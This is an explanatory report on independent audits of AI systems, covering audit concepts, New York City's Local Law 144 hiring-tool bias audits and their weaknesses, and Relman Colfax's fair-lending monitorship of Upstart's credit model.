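# Independent audits of AI systems in critical industries: when to require them and what they can verify

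## What an independent audit of an AI system is

An independent audit of an AI system is a structured examination of the system, or the organisation behind it, against stated criteria by a body that does not make, sell or use the system. Outside examiners already check company accounts, consumer products and food supply chains, but the practice is young for AI. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies in Britain's market for AI assurance, the wider business of testing AI systems and vouching for them, but third-party firms made up only a small part of that market. Lawmakers and companies now want more independent audits. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, a September 2026 article from the US advocacy group Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), describes proposals ranging from audits of particular uses of AI to a government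 body that would approve systems before release.

Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, found that people often use "auditing", "impact assessment", "red-teaming", "evaluation" and "assurance" interchangeably. A buyer can easily order one of these and believe it has bought another.

### The parts of an audit

Suppose a welfare agency cannot investigate every claim it pays. It buys a model that scores each claim by how likely it is to involve error or fraud, and its investigators investigate the claims with the highest scores. The software company that built the model is the developer ("provider" in EU law). The agency is the deployer, because it uses the model on real people. The auditee is whichever of the two the auditor examines.

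The International Organization for Standardization (ISO)'s *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process in which the auditor gathers objective evidence and uses it to judge how far the auditee fulfils the criteria. ISO wrote this definition for management systems, but all of it can apply to AI systems. *Assurance Engagements other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information*, from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which sets rules for accountants, says the purpose of assurance work is to raise the confidence of "intended users" other than the party responsible for what is being examined. Together, the two texts identify six parts of an audit.

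| Part | What it is | In the benefits example |
|---|---|---|
| Object | The thing under examination | The scoring model, the agency's way of using it, or both |
| Criteria | The rule, standard or published claim that the auditor judges against | A ban on ethnic discrimination; the developer's claim that four in ten top-ranked files contain an error |
| Evidence | Verifiable records, test results and statements | Scores for past claims, investigators' files, interviews with staff |
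| Auditor | The body that gathers and judges the evidence | An audit firm, a university team or a regulator |
| Opinion | The conclusion on how far the object meets the criteria | The model meets the accuracy claim but breaches the ban on discrimination |
| Reader | Whoever will rely on the opinion | Parliament, claimants, the agency's board |

An audit's findings depend on what it examines. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) separates audits of the technical model, of the application built on it, and of the governance around it. An auditor who examines only the model could find the benefit scores accurate and never learn that investigators treat a high score as proof of fraud. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal by advocates of auditing the leading AI developers, uses the term "abstraction error" for drawing a wrong conclusion about a whole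 system from a correct finding about one part.

Criteria limit an opinion in the same way. A discriminatory model can pass an audit if accuracy is the only criterion. Bogen advises evaluators to set the range of acceptable results before they run a test, so that nobody can change it after seeing the results. For AI, that range often doesn't exist. The UK government noted that technical standards are still in development, so nobody can say exactly what requirements auditors should hold a system to.

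The auditor's opinion makes the audit usable by outsiders. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) says that an external audit must reach a result, such as pass or fail, so that the people who rely on it can act. Diakopoulos stresses that an audit produces information but does not by itself hold anyone to account, so somebody still has to act on it. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want auditors to state the conditions under which it holds. For example, if the developer retrains the benefits model in March, an opinion from January describes the earlier version.

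### Activities that resemble an audit

In an internal review, the agency checks its own system, for example by having its data team compare error rates across groups of claimants each quarter. Insiders have the best access and can fix a fault before it harms anyone, but they report to the people whose work they judge. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* classes internal review as self-assessment, along with reviews by outside contractors who lack robust safeguards against conflicts of interest.

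An impact assessment identifies what might go wrong and who might be affected. Before buying the model, the agency could consider whether it would flag people with irregular earnings as suspicious, and what a wrongful investigation would do to them. The assessment lists risks and planned precautions. Organisations typically write these assessments themselves and need not reach a verdict. An audit can also take place before launch, but it uses evidence to test whether a claim is true or a rule has been met.

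A capability evaluation measures what the model can do. Testers might run it on 10,000 old claims whose outcome the agency already knows, and report how many of the faulty ones it ranks near the top. *Audit Cards* (2025) describes the evaluation as the underlying test that an auditor runs on the model during an audit. The audit's criteria define what result is good enough.

In red teaming, testers try to make the system fail. In the benefits case, they might submit invented claims to learn which false details lower the score, or whether a foreign-sounding name raises it. Bogen points out that the term covers two jobs. Looking for unforeseen harms calls for a broad mix of testers who are free to choose their methods, while testing a particular safeguard calls for specialists and a set protocol. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends pairing red teaming with wider testing. This helps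 because a red team can show that a weakness exists, but a week of failed attacks is little evidence of how the model treats ordinary claimants.

Certification is a formal statement that something meets a standard, usually after an audit. A certification body might examine the software company against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI, and issue a certificate. That certificate covers how the company runs itself and does not show whether this particular model ranks claimants fairly. Accreditation is confirmation by a national body, such as UKAS in Britain, that the certifier is competent and impartial. EU product law has a related procedure, conformity assessment, which the maker or an outside body carries out, depending on the product.

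Much published work does not make these distinctions clearly. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of writing on audits of integrated AI systems, found that over half of the documents specified no auditor role and that most of the audits lacked an external, independent auditor. It concluded that the audits resembled evaluations more than formal audits.

### Who counts as independent

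Auditors classify their work by their relationship to the organisation they examine. In ISO's terms, a first-party audit is an organisation's audit of itself. In a second-party audit, someone with an interest in the organisation examines it, as when the welfare agency sends its own staff to inspect the software company. In a third-party audit, an independent body, such as a certifier or a regulator, examines the organisation.

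Payment complicates this classification. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) counts any auditor under contract to the developer as second-party, including the big accounting firms, and keeps "third-party" for organisations with no contractual tie. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) observes that work by journalists, academics and non-profit groups is not conventionally counted as auditing, however much it has exposed. The broad sense of "independent audit" includes both hired firms and uninvited outsiders, as long as they do not make, sell or use the system and they judge it against stated criteria. It leaves open who paid and on what terms, so that has to be checked for each audit.

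Independence comes in degrees. Bogen looks at whether the developer or deployer controls which systems the assessor may examine, what questions the assessor may ask, and whether the findings are published. If the welfare agency hires an accounting firm, writes its questions and can withhold its report, the firm is a third party but has little independence. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* lists remedies from other fields: bans on selling other services to the auditee, legal liability for false assurance, and government selection of the auditor. Brundage and colleagues add disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the industry.

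### What the auditor may see

Black-box access means that the auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. With the benefits model, the auditor could submit pairs of invented claims that are identical except for the claimant's nationality, and compare the scores.

White-box access lets the auditor inspect the model's parameters (the numbers set during training) and follow the computation that turns a claim into a score. This could show how strongly the score depends on a postcode, even for combinations of facts that no test claim contained.

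Documentary access gives the auditor training data, logs, design documents and staff testimony. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) calls a close equivalent "outside-the-box" access. With it, the auditor might discover that the developer trained the model on past investigations, and that investigators had for years concentrated on a few neighbourhoods. Running test claims or inspecting the parameters would not reveal that history directly.

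Brundage and colleagues include training data in white-box access, whereas *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) says that white-box access typically leaves it out. An audit contract that promises "white-box access" may therefore leave unclear whether the auditor will get the training data. "Gray-box" access gives a partial view of the model's workings, such as the raw values behind an answer. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, found that extra data or computing power can sometimes substitute for more access. An auditor may also need access from two organisations, as in the benefits case, where the developer holds the parameters and the agency holds the investigators' files.

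### How much confidence an opinion expresses

Assurance is the confidence that an audit gives its reader, and the IAASB recognises two levels of it. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then states an opinion, for example that the agency's published error rate is correct in all material respects. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk, and states only that nothing came to the auditor's attention to suggest that the published error rate is materially wrong.

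Limited assurance is much weaker than reasonable assurance, because an auditor who looks in fewer places has fewer chances to notice problems, but to a casual reader both conclusions sound like a pass. Even reasonable assurance is high rather than absolute. Brundage and colleagues use the phrase "expectations gap" for the difference between what the public thinks audits guarantee, such as the absence of fraud, and the narrower job that auditors do. They propose a four-level scale for AI developers, on which only the top two levels aim to deal with deliberate deception.

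The IAASB also distinguishes attestation engagements, in which the auditor checks someone else's measurements, from direct engagements, in which the auditor does the measuring. If the agency calculates its own error rate and the auditor attests to it, the opinion covers that figure but may not include a breakdown by nationality if the agency never calculated one.

### Four meanings of transparency

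Laws and company policies often promise that an AI system will be "transparent". For the benefits model, that promise could mean any of four things:

1. The agency has published the information that the law requires, for example an entry in a public register.
2. The published information is accurate.
3. Claimants learn that a model helped to select their file, and receive a true explanation of why it did.
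4. Someone can reconstruct a decision from records: which version of the model ran, on what data, with what score, and what the investigator then did.

An agency can manage some of these and fail at the rest. The register entry may appear on time but describe last year's model, or it may be accurate but no claimant ever hears of it. A toolkit from CDDO, a digital office of the British government, lists as a risk that users and affected people do not understand how a system works and decides, or do not know that they are dealing with AI. A letter can address that risk in general terms and still give a reason that played no part in the score. If the agency keeps no logs, nobody can check the letter when the case reaches a court three years later.

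Publishing a document and having it checked are separate steps, done by different people. The agency chooses what to publish, and the checker needs the evidence behind the document and the freedom to contradict it. Brundage and colleagues note that public information about AI systems rarely reveals the exact conditions of a test, or whether a company softened or withheld bad results. They also accept that some details should stay confidential. The benefits agency has a fair reason not to publish its scoring rules, because fraudsters would read them. An auditor can study the rules in private and publish a conclusion, much as an accountant reads ledgers that shareholders never see. If the findings are not published, the agency learns what is wrong but the claimants do not.

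### Critical industries and fundamental rights

A working definition of a critical industry is one in which a bad decision or a breakdown can injure people, cut off an essential service, or deprive someone of liberty or income. The industries usually listed are health, finance, transport, energy, policing and public benefits. Energy and transport are included mainly because a failure can harm many people at once. Policing and public benefits are included because officials make decisions about individuals who often cannot go elsewhere. Some lists are broader, such as that of Anulekha Nandi, writing for the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, which includes hiring and housing alongside criminal justice, finance and healthcare. Hiring fits the definition, even though it is not an essential service, because an applicant misjudged by an employer's software may lose a livelihood.

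Fundamental rights are protections in constitutions and human-rights treaties that take priority over ordinary concerns about convenience and cost. Four come up most often with AI systems: non-discrimination, privacy, due process (the right to know the case against you, to answer it, and to have someone impartial review it) and social security. The benefits model can affect all four. It may single out claimants by nationality, it uses family and bank records, it can trigger an investigation without the claimant ever learning why, and wrongly stopping payments can leave a household with nothing to live on.

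## Bias audits of hiring tools in New York City

In July 2023 New York City became the first jurisdiction in the world to require independent audits of commercial decision software, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024). New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) requires employers to have certain hiring tools audited every year for differences in outcome by sex and race, and to publish a summary. The Council passed the bill 38 to 4 (Fortune, 2021). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) then wrote the detailed rules and began enforcing them on July 5, 2023.

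### What the law requires

Local Law 144 applies to an "automated employment decision tool", which is software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to produce a score, category, ranking or recommendation about a candidate. The law applies only when an employer uses the tool to screen people for a job or promotion tied to an office in the city. It covers early screening as well as the final choice. It does not cover searching a database for people who might be invited to apply, because they are not yet candidates.

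The tool must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgment, and DCWP's rule defines that phrase narrowly. An employer meets the definition if it relies on the tool's output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached on other grounds. Suppose two firms buy the same résumé-scoring program. The first bases 40% of its decision on the score and 30% each on an interview and a written test, so it needs an audit. The second gives the interview 40% and the score 30%, so it doesn't need one.

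An employer covered by the law may use the tool only if an independent auditor has audited it in the past year. The auditor must not have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and during the audit must not work for the employer or the vendor or have a significant financial interest in either. DCWP does not approve auditors or keep a list of them, according to its guidance for employers, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). A vendor may commission an audit of its own product, but the employer remains legally responsible for ensuring that the tool has been audited.

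The employer must then post a summary of the audit on the employment section of its website. The summary must give the date, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group and how each group fared. It must also state how many people the auditor left out because their race or sex was unknown. The employer must add the date it began using the tool and keep the page up for at least six months after it last uses the tool.

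Employers must notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool on them and tell them which qualifications or characteristics it will assess. A general notice on the employer's website is enough. The notice must explain how to request an alternative selection process, but the employer does not have to offer one, so candidates have no general right to opt out.

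A first violation costs up to $500, and each later one costs between $500 and $1,500. Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation, and so is a failure to give notice. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, though they note that the law is unclear on whether violations accumulate per tool, per applicant or per job posting.

Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. An employer can publish a very unequal result and keep using the tool without violating it, because the law, according to DCWP, "does not require any specific actions" after an audit. The auditor therefore has no criterion for judging the evidence, and the published summary is closer to a set of measurements than to an audit opinion. Federal, state and city bans on discrimination still apply, and DCWP sends discrimination complaints to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

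### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

The main measurement is the impact ratio. The auditor calculates each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants whom the tool moves forward, and divides it by the highest selection rate of any group. If 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool moves 50 men and 40 women forward, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4. The impact ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8.

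That result is exactly at the threshold of the four-fifths rule, a guideline of the US agencies that enforce employment law. They generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a selection method disadvantages a group, whether intentionally or not. If 39 women had advanced, the ratio would have been 0.78, below the threshold. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the main federal agency involved, calls the guideline "merely a rule of thumb". A low ratio is a reason to investigate, but it does not settle whether the employer broke the law. New York adopted the ratio from the federal guidelines but not the threshold.

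Auditors calculate the impact ratio for two sexes, seven racial or ethnic categories and the fourteen combinations of the two, for a total of 23 ratios in a full audit. They may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. DCWP's rule shows how to carry out an audit using the example of a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". In the example, 12 of 16 Hispanic men score above the median but only 3 of 12 Asian women do, which gives Asian women an impact ratio of 0.33. An employer that published such a result would have met its obligation.

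The culture-fit example also involves a weakness in how the rule treats tools that give scores. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants, but few employers advance half of the people who apply. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, giving a perfect impact ratio of 1.0. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 18 of them are men, the impact ratio for interviews is 2 ÷ 18, or 0.11, and the required calculation would not detect this disparity.

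### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues tried to collect every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. The team came from three universities and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which campaigns on discrimination in hiring. DCWP keeps no public register of audits, so six researchers spent hundreds of hours checking careers pages, privacy policies, auditors' websites and search results, and comparing their list with those of other researchers. Some employers had replaced the earlier audit with the new year's at the same web address. The team began saving permanent copies, but one report disappeared before they could verify it.

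The team collected 44 reports containing 116 audits, since a single report can cover several tools or positions. Thirty-one organisations had posted the reports, and eleven auditors had written them. The team found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although in an industry survey more than 98% of those companies used applicant-tracking software, which often has automated features.

In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios were for race or for race and sex combined; none were for sex alone. Wright and colleagues had reported from a smaller sample that nearly all ratios were above 0.8. The findings are compatible because Wright's team counted individual ratios, while Gerchick and colleagues counted audits with at least one low ratio. With up to 23 ratios in an audit, most audits can contain a low one even if only a small share of all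 ratios are low. Some of the low ratios will also reflect sampling error in small groups.

Where the data came from matters more than either figure. Three quarters of the reports relied on historical data, from real use of the tool on real applicants. The rule allows an auditor to pool such data from several employers, and an employer may rely on the pooled audit if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool before. The employers need not be filling the same kind of job. Gerchick and colleagues found that readers often could not tell how much of the data, if any, came from the employer whose website they were on. An invented case shows what pooling can hide:

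| Employer | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 50 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 0.20 |
| Nine other employers | 450 of 900 | 450 of 900 | 1.00 |
| All ten, pooled | 500 of 1,000 | 460 of 1,000 | 0.92 |

Employer A could post the pooled figure of 0.92 and comply with the law. This matters because employers choose their own cut-off scores, so the same tool can treat women fairly at one company and badly at another. The researchers found that reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, all for tools from the vendor HireVue, probably used the same underlying results. Pooling could be a legitimate explanation, but the reports did not make clear whether the data had been pooled.

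Another 16% of the reports used test data, meaning any data other than records of real use. The rule permits this when there is too little historical data for a statistically significant audit, and DCWP also suggests it in guidance for employers that have never collected applicants' race or sex. DCWP sets no requirements for how auditors create the data. Some audits used invented scores generated with `random.uniform`, a Python function that picks a number from a range with every value equally likely. These scores have no connection with the tool, so with enough invented applicants, every group will come out nearly equal however the tool behaves. In other audits, the test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

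In 54% of audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which cannot happen if the auditor divides by the highest rate, as the rule requires. In 86% of audits, the researchers could not find the date the employer began using the tool, though the law requires employers to publish it. One auditor issued "passed" verdicts despite lacking demographic data on the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit by that firm in which a tool had failed.

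Local Law 144 does not specify what access an auditor must have, and the audit reports rarely stated what access the auditor had. The required calculations use only a list of applicants with each person's demographic group and result, so an auditor can do them without running the tool. In interviews that Gerchick and colleagues cite, auditors described serious difficulty getting the data they felt they needed. Most employers lease their tools, and Wright and colleagues point out that employers and their auditors typically lack direct access to the vendor's training data or the workings of the software. A bias audit can therefore show that Black applicants advance less often than white applicants, but it does little to explain why.

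### Applicants whose race or sex is unknown

Many applicants decline to state their race or sex, or the employer never asks. In 83% of the audits, this information was missing for at least some applicants, and in several, those applicants far outnumbered the rest. The auditor must report the number of applicants with missing information but leaves them out of the calculation. DCWP bars inferred data from bias audits, so auditors cannot estimate a person's race from a name or address.

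Gerchick and colleagues worked out how far the missing people could change a result. Take a group with *n* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and let *x* be the number of applicants whose group is unknown. The group's true selection rate is lowest if all the unknown applicants belong to it and the tool rejected every one. It is highest if they all belong to it and the tool selected every one. The true rate therefore lies between these bounds:

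*s* ÷ (*n* + *x*) ≤ true selection rate ≤ (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*n* + *x*)

Suppose the tool selected 25 of the 50 applicants known to belong to a group, a reported selection rate of 0.5, and the group of another 20 applicants is unknown. If all 20 belong to this group, its actual selection rate could be as low as 25 ÷ 70, or 0.36, if none of them were selected, and as high as 45 ÷ 70, or 0.64, if all of them were.

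To calculate the range of possible impact ratios, the researchers divided both bounds by the selection rate of the most selected group, which they held fixed. If that rate is 0.6, the employer in this example will publish an impact ratio of 0.5 ÷ 0.6 = 0.83, which is above 0.8, but the true ratio could be anything from 0.60 to 1.07. When the researchers applied the method to the real audits that disclosed how many people were missing, they found that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8.

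The researchers acknowledge that the 70% figure depends on an extreme assumption, since the applicants whose group is unknown are unlikely to all belong to the same one. When they assumed that these applicants were divided among groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the share fell to 28%. Both figures measure how many of the reassuring results depend on applicants whose group the auditor didn't know, not how many tools discriminate.

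Auditors could reduce this uncertainty without asking applicants any more questions. An employer does not know the race of the 20 missing applicants, but it does know how many of them it selected, and Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors publish that number. If the tool selected 10 of the 20, the group's rate is between 25 ÷ 60 and 35 ÷ 60, which narrows the range from 0.36–0.64 to 0.42–0.58.

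### Why a missing audit proves nothing

Wright and colleagues had 155 students act as job seekers and search the websites of 391 employers about five months after enforcement began. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13.

The data cannot show that the roughly 95% of employers without a visible audit were breaking the law. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool falls within the definition, and outsiders cannot see how much weight it gives to a score. An employer for which the students found no audit may use no such tool, may never have heard of the law, or may have concluded that its tool is exempt. It may still be looking for an auditor, or have posted the report where the students could not find it. It may also have commissioned an audit and kept the result private, which would be a violation. Researchers can therefore count only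 the employers that comply. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", meaning that the absence of an audit is not evidence of either compliance or non-compliance.

The same freedom may distort the published results. An employer that sees a bad result has a reason not to publish it, because the figures could help a rejected applicant or a federal agency bring a discrimination case, which can cost far more than a fine under Local Law 144. An employer can also leave the law's scope by giving the tool's score less weight on paper. Wright and colleagues suggest that this discretion may help explain why so many of the published ratios were above 0.8. If so, the published audits come from the employers with the best results, and their averages will make the industry look fairer than it is.

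### The case for the law

The law's defenders can point to a new public record. Wright and colleagues criticise the law but credit it with creating a market for algorithm auditors and increasing public knowledge of some of the tools in use. Most of what critics know about the audits comes from the law's publication requirement. Gerchick's team could discover the randomly generated scores because the law requires employers to explain where their data came from, and the 116 audits are now an open dataset that anyone can reanalyse.

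There is also a case for leaving out a pass mark. Discrimination in hiring was already illegal, so the city could add information without setting a second legal standard. A strict threshold might have backfired under the present definition, because an employer with a bad result could more easily give the score less weight than repair the tool. DCWP gave a similar reason for its loose rules on test data, saying they would allow best practices to develop in a fast-moving field.

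A critic quoted by Fortune in 2021 complained that the bill had been watered down until it effectively required employers only to meet existing civil-rights law. The benefit to job seekers has been small. They were supposed to be able to read the audits and avoid employers with biased tools, but Wright's students found the documents hard to locate and use. Three firms (Holistic AI, DCI Consulting Group and BABL AI) produced more than half of the audit reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected. Under the law, employers have been able to find auditors, and auditors have been able to produce figures every year. The law has done much less to ensure that the figures describe the employer's own hiring, which would take tighter rules on data rather than more audits of the present kind.

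### How the city has enforced it

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to a law firm's summary, DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. DCWP had not used its own formal workbook for such reviews or asked the city's technology office for help.

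Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the potential problems concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting of results. Both write for DCI Consulting Group, which sells bias audits and so stands to gain from stricter enforcement. They also explain that the 32 companies came from lists compiled by Cornell University and the ACLU of employers that had published audits. The comparison therefore tests how well DCWP checked employers that had at least tried to comply. It does not measure how many others failed to publish a required audit.

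DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find those others, but it received only two in the whole period under review, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026), a local news report. One reason is poor call routing by 311, the city's public hotline. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls, 75% never reached DCWP, and an operator told one caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. Even if every call got through, complaints would have limits, because applicants seldom know whether a tool scored them or how much the score counted.

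The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. The first point is weak because an agency that rarely looks for violations will have little evidence of how common they are. DCWP accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, consult the technology office, monitor whether audits are renewed each year, and make more use of interviews and demonstrations of the tools. However, it declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, and would not commit to fully investigating the potential violations the Comptroller had identified.

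A few weeks later, in January 2026, Samuel Levine became DCWP commissioner under a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani. Levine had run consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) lists hidden fees and subscription traps as the administration's first priorities. By November, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a warning to the law firm's clients, had also listed algorithmic decision-making among the agency's early concerns. It reported a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and advised companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. In a speech that autumn, Levine stressed enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). It is unclear how much of the new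 capacity has gone to Local Law 144.

The audit requirements have barely changed. The city's official page for the rule still lists the version that took effect in July 2023. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how automated tools affect the city's own employees but does not change what private employers must do. A bill that Council Member Julie Won introduced in May 2026 would create an office within DCWP to receive complaints about AI, including its use in hiring. According to Hoodline, that office could recommend enforcement action but not impose penalties.

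## The outside monitor of Upstart's lending model

New York's bias audits only measure how a tool treats each group. Between 2020 and 2024, the American civil-rights law firm Relman Colfax did a much broader review of the credit model used by Upstart, an online platform whose software assesses borrowers for banks and investors. The firm looked for unequal results, tested whether the model's inputs stood in for race, and searched for a fairer version. Two of Upstart's critics had agreed to the arrangement: the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (LDF), which works for racial justice, and the Student Borrower Protection Center (SBPC). *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2021), the first public report, introduced the project in April of that year. Under the same title, the firm published a report on methods and early findings in November 2021, one on alternative models in 2022,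 and a final report in 2024.

### How the monitorship began

Upstart's model uses more than 1,500 variables, including some about education. In February 2020 the SBPC published the results of a black-box test in which it requested quotes from Upstart's website on a $30,000 loan for an invented 24-year-old New Yorker, changing only the college. A graduate of Howard University, a historically Black institution, would have paid $3,499 more over the life of the loan than a graduate of New York University. Upstart replied that about half of the differences arose because its model and the credit report behind the quotes had changed during the two and a half months of testing. The SBPC disagreed, and outsiders could not determine who was right.

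Senators then questioned Upstart, which disclosed that it grouped colleges by their students' average admission-test scores. More than 95% of historically Black colleges fell in the bottom half of its ranking. Upstart dropped the test scores before the monitorship began and instead grouped colleges by graduates' incomes, adjusted so that colleges with mostly minority students had the same average as the rest. Relman Colfax tested only the revised model and did not measure what the changes had achieved, so the monitorship never resolved the original dispute.

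### Who paid, and what the monitor could see

The three parties signed the NAACP Legal Defense Fund's *Auditing Agreement* (2020) that December. Upstart paid the monitor's costs, up to $1.75 million, but the fee could not depend on the findings, and Upstart could not dismiss the monitor without good cause. All three parties could comment on drafts, and the monitor had the final say. Upstart promised to adopt the monitor's recommendations. In return, LDF and the SBPC promised not to sue Upstart over discrimination by its platform while the agreement lasted. If Upstart rejected a recommendation, they could withdraw and sue, but they could not ask a court to make Upstart comply with the agreement.

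The monitor's access fell between black-box and white-box. Upstart supplied applicant data, a list of variables and its pricing software, but it did not have to reveal source code or details of its algorithm beyond what the monitor judged reasonably necessary. The monitor built a replica of the core model, used it to search for alternatives, and then checked promising ones inside Upstart's own systems. For the first proxy tests, it worked mostly with generic labels instead of the variables' names. Relman Colfax later wrote that the confidentiality safeguards made the work much slower than testing by a lender or a regulator.

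The agreement also barred the monitor from publishing specific test results. The public reports show that Black applicants' approval rate was less than 90% of white applicants' rate, but they omit the rates themselves, a kind of figure that New York's employers must publish.

### Estimating race from names and addresses

US lenders usually have no record of an applicant's race except on mortgages. The monitor therefore used estimates that Upstart had already made with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which uses a person's surname and address to calculate the probability that they belong to each racial group. New York bars such estimates from its bias audits.

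The monitor did not assign each person to one group. Someone with a 50% probability of being Black and a 50% probability of being white counted as half a person in each. Here is how that works with three invented applicants:

| Applicant | Probability Black | Probability white | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | Denied |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | Approved |
| C | 0.1 | 0.9 | Approved |

The estimated Black approval rate is (0.5 + 0.1) ÷ 1.5, or 40%. The white rate is (0.5 + 0.9) ÷ 1.5, or 93%. The method doesn't require any applicant's actual race, but errors in the probabilities lead to errors in the estimated rates. The monitor left out Native American and multiracial applicants because BISG is too unreliable for them.

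### Measuring the disparity

The monitor compared approval rates using an impact ratio, as in New York, but always divided by the white rate rather than the highest rate. It considered a ratio below 0.90 worth investigating if chance was an unlikely explanation. Relman Colfax justified a stricter threshold than the four-fifths rule by arguing that a lender can adjust an automated model and predict the effect fairly precisely, which is much harder with an ordinary hiring test.

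To compare interest rates, the monitor divided the difference between two groups' average rates by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely rates vary among all applicants. It investigated results above 0.30. If Black applicants paid 20% on average, white applicants paid 18%, and the standard deviation was 5 percentage points, the result would be 0.40.

The monitor chose not to adjust for credit scores or other signs of creditworthiness. Adjusting for them would have meant assuming that those criteria were necessary, when a different set might predict repayment equally well and exclude fewer Black applicants. An unadjusted disparity is therefore only a reason to look for alternatives.

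In data from early 2021, only Black applicants had an approval ratio below 0.90. Women were also approved less often than men, but by a smaller margin. Black, Hispanic and female applicants were offered somewhat higher interest rates, but the differences were within the 0.30 threshold. Black applicants' approval ratio was still below 0.90 in early 2022.

### Testing for proxies

US law has long forbidden lenders to use race, or a close proxy for it, in a credit model. A proxy is a variable that predicts repayment only or mainly because it is correlated with race. A small neighbourhood can be a proxy because US housing is so segregated.

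To look for proxies, the monitor, Relman Colfax, tried to predict borrowers' estimated race from Upstart's variables. It graded the predictions with an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model finds more members of a group and mislabels fewer other people as members. Guessing at random, in proportion to each group's share of borrowers, scored 0.434. Two models that used all of Upstart's variables scored 0.495 and 0.480, and the monitor considered the improvement too small to matter. No single variable stood out. For sex, the score rose from 0.649 to at most 0.748, and the monitor again judged the gain insubstantial.

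For age, however, the score for predicting whether a borrower was 62 or older rose from 0.062 to as much as 0.557. The monitor then retrained Upstart's model separately on younger and older borrowers, with and without the variables that revealed age. If a variable is useful only for telling old from young, it should add nothing within either group. These variables still improved the predictions somewhat, so the monitor concluded that they were not merely proxies for age. It still advised Upstart to make some of them, including graduation year, even less precise, and Upstart did.

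These tests examine variables one at a time or as a whole set, but a machine-learning model also creates its own combinations of them. Two variables that each reveal little about race could reveal a good deal together. The monitor had no way to check the combinations inside Upstart's model, so although it found no proxies, it could not rule them out.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

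A model without proxies can still have a disparate impact, meaning it disadvantages one group without anyone intending it. When the monitorship began, regulators read the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), the main US law against discrimination in lending, as forbidding this in some cases. A lender had to show that the model served a legitimate business need, and even then the model could be unlawful if a less discriminatory one would meet that need.

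A lender's goals of predicting accurately and reducing disparity can conflict. In a hypothetical example, a lender has 100 white and 100 Black applicants, and its prediction is correct if it approves someone who would repay or denies someone who would default.

| Model | White approvals | Black approvals | Impact ratio | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 48 | 0.80 | 170 of 200 |
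| B | 60 | 56 | 0.93 | 168 of 200 |
| C | 60 | 60 | 1.00 | 164 of 200 |

Model B approves eight more Black applicants than Model A, of whom three would repay and five would default. It therefore corrects three of Model A's mistakes but makes five new ones, and accuracy falls from 85% to 84%. Model C approves four more people than Model B, all of whom would default, which lowers accuracy to 82%. The lender must decide whether either of these lower accuracies is as good as 85% for its purposes.

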